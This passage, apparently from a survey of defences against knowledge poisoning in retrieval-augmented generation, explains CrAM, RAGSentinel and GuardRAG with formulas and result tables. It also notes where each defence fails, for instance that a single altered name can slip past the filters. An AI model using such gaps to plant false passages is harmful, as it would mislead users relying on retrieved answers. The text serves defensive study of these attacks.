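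Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CrAM*, keep every passage but make the model pay less attention to doubtful ones. Each attention head in a model divides its attention among the tokens of the input, in shares that add up to 1. CrAM starts with a credibility score for each passage and rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1:

scaled credibility = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

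It multiplies each token's share of attention by the scaled credibility of the token's passage, then increases the shares proportionally so that they add up to 100% again. Tokens in the question keep a credibility of 1. Suppose a head gives 50% of its attention to the altered war passage, 30% to a true one and 20% to the question. If the passages have credibility scores of 1 and 10, these scale to 0 and 1, and the head's attention becomes 0%, 60% and 40%.

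CrAM changes only some of the attention heads. To choose them, Deng and colleagues took 100 questions, each with a known false passage, and muted that passage in one head at a time. They ranked the heads by how much this lowered the probability of the planted answer, then used a second set of questions to decide how many of the top-ranked heads to change.

The rescaling could cause problems on clean text. Two true passages with scores of 9 and 10 also end up at 0 and 1, so the chosen heads would completely ignore the one that scored 9. If all the scores are equal, the formula divides by zero, so the system needs a separate rule for that case.

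The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave an answer that exactly matched the reference.

| Passages | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 55.7% |
| Four retrieved | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| Four retrieved, one false | 16.0% | 36.8% |
| Four retrieved, one false, with CrAM | 36.9% | 64.4% |

On Natural Questions, CrAM did better with the false passage than ordinary RAG did without it. The researchers suggest that some false passages mentioned the correct answer while denying it, and that the model could still find the answer there.

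Deng and colleagues obtained these results with perfect credibility scores, giving every retrieved passage a 10 and every false one a 1. The results therefore show how well a model can use a warning once something else has found the falsehood. The researchers also report gains when GPT-3.5 assigned the scores, which is closer to real use. The paper's two measures, exact match and F1, compare answers only with the correct one, so the 63% of answers on Natural Questions that didn't match under CrAM could be echoes, inventions or rewordings. CrAM also needs access to the model's internals.

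### Removing suspicious passages

The filter that Quan and colleagues propose, RAGSentinel, removes passages that differ from the majority. A separate, smaller model reads the question alone and then the question with each passage. The system records how each passage changes that model's internal state:

shift = state after question and passage − state after question alone

The filter subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the passages' shared topic. It then finds a central point that a few unusual passages can't move far, and scores each passage by its distance from that point and from its nearest neighbours. The language model receives only the lowest-scoring passages, at most half of the total.

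Quan and colleagues prove that this removes every false passage if false ones are in the minority and their shifts are far enough from those of true ones. A passage with one altered name may not meet the second condition, since almost all its text is the same as the original. Their tests used passages written or optimised to push a planted answer, so they don't show whether the method would remove a passage with one altered name.

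The next table averages their results for Llama 3.1 8B over three sets of 100 questions, with ten passages per question. The last column subtracts correct and planted answers from the total. The result is a minimum because a response that names both answers may be subtracted twice.

| Method | Correct, clean passages | Correct, one false passage | Planted answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 80% | 53% | 40% | 7% |
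| RobustRAG | 67% | 71% | 12% | 18% |
| Astute RAG | 79% | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| CrAM | 78% | 65% | 31% | 4% |
| RAGSentinel | 68% | 66% | 5% | 29% |

RAGSentinel had the lowest rate of planted answers, but it was not the most accurate method. Compared with ordinary RAG, it cut planted answers by 36 percentage points but raised correct ones by only 13, while Astute RAG cut planted answers by 25 points and raised correct ones by 21. At least 29% of RAGSentinel's responses were neither correct nor planted, and the paper doesn't report how many of these were abstentions.

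RAGSentinel also lost 12 points of accuracy on clean passages with this model, and 2 and 4 points with the other two models. This is probably because it always discards half of the passages, and sometimes the discarded half contains the answer. (RobustRAG appears to do better with a false passage than without one, so differences of a few points may be noise.)

GuardRAG, from Jiao and colleagues, makes nearly the opposite assumption. An attacker who plants several passages for the same false answer will tend to make them unusually similar, so GuardRAG looks for passages that agree too closely. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by meaning. Among groups of three or more, it deletes the one with the highest score:

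suspicion = relevance to the question × log(group size + 1) / average distance from the group's centre

A single altered passage can't form a group of three, so GuardRAG would usually leave the Taiwan sentence in place. It can also treat accurate passages as an attack because they agree with one another. With clean passages alone, it removed 11% of them and its answers were right 90% of the time. When the researchers added paraphrases of correct passages, it removed 36% and accuracy fell to 72%. News reports of the same event often resemble one another in this way.

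One GuardRAG experiment shows what can happen when a filter removes a falsehood without replacing it. In it, Llama 2 13B answered HotpotQA questions from five passages, three of which were false.

| Set-up | Correct | Planted answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five passages, no filter | 22% | 76% | 2–24% |
| Five passages, filter | 60% | 8% | 32–40% |
| Ten passages, filter | 86% | 3% | 11–14% |

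The last column is a range because one response can contain both the correct and the planted answer, but the ranges in the first two rows don't overlap. With five passages, the filter removed most of the echoes but increased the share of answers that were neither correct nor planted. That share fell when the system retrieved ten passages, which gave the model more true text to answer from. Jiao and colleagues don't sort these answers further, so some may be abstentions or correct answers worded differently, and the rest are misreadings or hallucinated answers.
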